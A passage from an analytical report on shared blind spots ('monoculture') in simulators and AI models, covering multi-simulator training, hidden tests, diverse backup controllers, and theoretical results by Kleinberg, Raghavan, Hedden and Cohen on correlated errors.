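Training in several simulators makes it harder for a controller to exploit an error in one of them, because the same action fails in the others. In the humanoid experiments by Lei and colleagues, the simulators ran in parallel, and each round of training took only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds longer than with the slowest simulator alone. Engineers still have to set up the machine in every simulator and keep the versions consistent.

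The lane-keeping tests by Sorokin and colleagues show why testing needs several simulators and why using them is difficult. One network drove a 70-metre road with three bends in Udacity but left its lane in BeamNG and Donkey. Another, which its developers had trained in CARLA, failed consistently in all three. After the team retrained it on recordings from all three simulators, it completed 16 trial roads in each without failing. These networks steer by camera images, so the graphics may have caused as much trouble as the physics. The experiments needed two computers because BeamNG does not run on Linux and Udacity would not run on the team's Windows machine.

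If two teams can both afford two simulators, they may do better to share both than to take one each. Suppose the simulators have a tenth of their errors in common, and a controller learns the right action wherever at least one of them is correct. Both teams' controllers are then at risk only in the 0.1% of situations that both simulators get wrong:

| Arrangement | P(one fails) | P(both fail) |
|---|---|---|
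| Each team trains in one simulator | 0.0060 | 0.00026 |
| Both teams train in both simulators | 0.0015 | 0.00025 |

Training in both simulators cuts individual failures by three quarters without adding double failures. The assumption behind this is optimistic, because when simulators disagree, a controller may learn a compromise that is wrong in the real world. Lei and colleagues found that adding an engine did not always help.

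Varying the simulated drivers, customers or opponents works similarly, as in CaRL's training among both IDM and replayed cars. But a varied population can still share a fault, as when all 31 language models simulated cooperative customers. Variety can also make a controller too cautious. If some simulated drivers take two seconds to react, a controller that must avoid every crash will wait for a gap wide enough for them, even when the approaching driver reacts faster.

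### Tests that developers cannot see

A test organizer can keep some scenarios and counterpart models secret so that developers cannot tune their products to them. Unfamiliar counterparts can reveal problems, as IDM cars did with the self-play driving policy. Kidd and Spivey's proposal to vary the clothing on test mannequins follows the same principle.

Hidden test scenarios that run in the same simulator as the public ones will miss the same physics and the same kinds of driver. They can also easily miss rare problems. A blind spot that affects one situation in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, so organizers have to look for difficult cases deliberately.

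A hidden test also becomes less useful with repeated use. A developer who submits many versions and sees the score each time can tune to the test without seeing a single scenario. Organizers can limit submissions, but developers then get less help in finding faults. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting the test, which was one of the Federal Reserve's reasons for publishing its stress-test models. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set of scenarios after using it and write new ones for the next round, so that outsiders can check the old test without developers being able to tune to the new one.

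### Field recordings and failure reports

The maintainers of a shared simulator can correct it using real-world recordings. A good correction reduces the blind spots shared by all its users, and nobody has to build a second simulator. This seems the most efficient remedy when engineers know what is wrong. After the Texas disturbances, for example, investigators could compare recorded output with the plants' models and find protection settings that the models left out.

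But a correction may fit the recordings without improving the controllers, as Singh found with the walking robot. Recordings of ordinary traffic also contain few crashes, and those made before automated cars were common can't show how drivers will treat such cars. Developers should train new controllers in the corrected simulator and test them on the real machine, instead of accepting a better fit as proof that the controllers will improve.

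Correcting the simulator does not fix controllers already in use. Their developers have to retrain or repair them, and may not do so promptly, as the second round of trips at Odessa showed.

Companies may also need to compare failures before anyone can recognize a shared error. If three carmakers each record two collisions in similar merges, each may blame the other driver. Comparing all six reports would suggest a common cause. NERC compared inverters from many makers and discovered that the makers had misread its frequency table in the same way.

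For this purpose, investigators need to know what happened in the crash, which simulator, traffic model and tests the developer used, in which versions, and whether the simulator reproduces the failure. Companies have reasons to withhold details about their simulators and tests, which could help competitors or people who sue. Even complete reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, so reporting can prevent a failure from recurring but seldom prevents the first one.

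### Backups built with different tools

A regulator or manufacturer can require the developers of a backup to use different tools from those used for the main controller. This targets double failures directly. In the earlier calculation, they were about 230 times rarer when the two simulators had no errors in common. It is also the most expensive option, since it requires a second team and a second set of tools. If the second set is less mature, the backup will be less reliable.

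Real backups will gain much less than a factor of 230, since even separately written programs tend to fail together, as Knight and Leveson found. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that companies increasingly use similar AI models to write, defend and test software, so a test may miss the mistakes that the software's author made. If two teams had the same AI model write their simulators, the simulators might share errors too.

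Different product names are weak evidence that simulators or AI models are independent. Simulators sold under different names can share code, as those built on PhysX do, and those with no code in common may still share recordings or simplifying assumptions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI developers train their models on heavily overlapping data.

Ross and colleagues found no benefit from choosing models from different developers. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similarly the models departed from a simple response to the price. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but pairs from the same developer were not significantly more alike than other pairs. The departures were so correlated that averaging any number of such models would cancel them out only about as well as averaging two independent models. However, seven models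 form only 21 pairs, which is too few to rule out an effect of the developer. Kim and colleagues studied a much larger collection and found more matching errors between models from the same developer.

A rule on backups should therefore specify whether the physics engine, the counterpart models, the source of the scenarios and the data behind them must differ. The manufacturer should then run both controllers on the same scenarios, preferably in a third environment, and count how often they fail together. Without that check, the company may pay for a second set of tools that does little to reduce shared failures.

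### The dispute over monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm without any unexpected shock. Critics of monoculture usually worry that such a shock will make everyone fail at once. In the paper's model, two employers choose from the same candidates. Each ranks them using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The employers then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

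Suppose two employers each hire one of three candidates whose values are evenly spaced, and rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. A recruiter ranks the best candidate last 14.3% of the time, and the algorithm does so 12.7% of the time. Each employer then does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% if both use their own recruiters. This is because both employers miss the best candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, whereas a second recruiter may correct the first one's mistake.

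The losses can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three employers, the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They describe the harm as possible but not inevitable. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if employers choose their sources of advice selfishly, and none can gain by switching sources, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what it would be under the best possible arrangement. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The result holds for any number of employers and sources. The proof requires every source to be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one,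 whatever the rest of the ranking looks like.

A simulator with a blind spot breaks this condition. In the merging example, it always ranks merging into a 9 m gap above waiting, which is wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the wrong order can be twice as likely as the right one, the best arrangement may be up to five times as good as the selfish one, rather than at most twice as good. With no restriction on the errors, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of employers. The twofold limit therefore does not cover the systematic errors that matter most here.

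### Hedden and Raghavan's defence

Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since defended monoculture. They examine three objections to it, mainly in hiring, and conclude that it is less harmful than its critics think.

The most common objection to a shared algorithm is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere will hire the next person on the list. They see a similar limit in lending, because creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend.

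This reply does not apply to controllers, because there is no limit on how many cars can brake for a pedestrian. If every maker's car misses reflective strips, people who wear them are in danger from all of those cars. Similarly, customers whose dialect confuses every company's AI agent will have trouble with all of them. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that monoculture can make exclusion worse where no such limit exists, and give the example of film awards, since every jury can honour the same actor.

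A second objection is that a single algorithm gives people one target to game. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can also game one of several algorithms, and that averaging the algorithms' scores can make real improvement more rewarding than gaming. This answer does apply to controllers. If nuPlan scored planners on the average of several traffic models and scoring rules, a trick that worked with only one of them would raise a planner's score less. A fault that every test missed would still not lower the score.

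Hedden and Raghavan take the third objection more seriously, which is that separate algorithms bring more information to a decision than one algorithm does. In their simulations, separate algorithms selected better candidates than a single algorithm of the same quality, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. Training both teams in both simulators relies on the same idea. However, averaging reduced the simulated employers' errors because those errors were independent, and it will not remove an error that every simulator makes. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that anyone could combine so many hiring methods in practice. Combining physics engines is easier, as Lei and colleagues demonstrated.

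Hedden and Raghavan also examine exploration, which means testing options that may be better than they look. If everyone shares the same information and picks what seems best, they may never retry a good option that had a few bad early results. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, a single group that shares all its information is more likely to misidentify the better of two options than several groups that don't share information with each other. Go programs that train by self-play have a similar problem because they stop trying plans that seem to lose. Experiments on real roads can injure people, so developers would have to do most of this exploring in simulators, which would bring back the simulators' errors.

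Hiring also differs from roads and grids because employers have a reason to look for people whom the shared algorithm overlooks: they can hire the good candidates they find. A carmaker gains much less from finding a rare failure that its competitors share, since buyers can hardly tell a car with that failure from one without it. Regulation may therefore have to supply the incentive.

In hiring, one employer's choice also pushes the next towards a different candidate, but in coupled physical systems one failure can make the next more likely. When a solar plant trips, the grid's frequency falls, and a large enough fall can trip other plants. In finance, Heinrich and colleagues note that similar portfolios can worsen a wave of selling, and that several such links acting together may raise the risk disproportionately. In such systems h can far exceed the break-even value of six, so Hedden and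 Raghavan's defence is weakest there. They leave domains with other structures to future work.

### Accurate predictors that do not err together

A developer with only one set of data may still want several controllers that fail in different situations. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study this for programs that answer yes-or-no questions. A learning method receives correctly labelled examples and has to return k predictors, each accurate on its own. Let q be the probability that a single predictor is wrong about a particular case. If each predictor had its own independent data, then

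P(all k wrong) = q^k

With q = 0.05 and three predictors, this is 0.000125. The cause of the errors determines whether a single dataset can do nearly as well.

Some errors come from random choices during training, such as a network's starting values. Running the training again with new random choices can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are stable in a particular sense. If two sets of data come from the same source and the method makes the same random choices with both, its answers about the case must agree with probability at least 1 − ρ. If q is also below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the data are such that

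P(all k wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

For q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and three predictors, the probability is guaranteed to be at most 0.008 for at least 90% of data sets, and it may be lower. But such stability requires a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues find that collecting separate data for each predictor is more efficient when there are only a few.

Other errors come from gaps in the data, which retraining cannot fill. If one recording in 10,000 contains an ambulance, a set of 10,000 recordings has a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of containing none, and every predictor trained on that set may fail with ambulances. Lowering that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 recordings, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 more. Cohen and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case.

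They also draw on an earlier result that two predictors trained on separate halves of a dataset can have a lower rate of joint error, averaged over all cases, than one predictor trained on everything and used twice. However, splitting does not reduce the joint risk from the missing ambulance, and it makes each predictor worse on its own. Each half of the 46,000 recordings has a 10% chance of containing no ambulances, and the chance that both halves contain none is 1%, the same as for the whole set.

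These theorems assume that the examples are correctly labeled and come from the world in which the predictors will work. Simulated data may not meet that condition. If every simulated driver brakes immediately when a car merges in front, a billion more simulated merges will not include a driver who is slow to brake, however the teams divide the data. To get controllers that fail in different situations, developers need real recordings or simulators with different errors, not just new random seeds.

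Cohen and colleagues also consider predictors that start from the same pretrained model. Suppose one pretrained model in ten has a flaw that makes any predictor built on it wrong half the time about a certain case, while predictors built on the others are always right. Two predictors built on the same pretrained model are both wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025. If their pretrained models come from separate training runs, the probability is 0.05² = 0.0025, a tenth as high. Repeating only the later training generally cannot repair such a flaw. Two carmakers that both start from Alpamayo should expect to inherit any flaw of this kind, even if they do all the remaining work separately.
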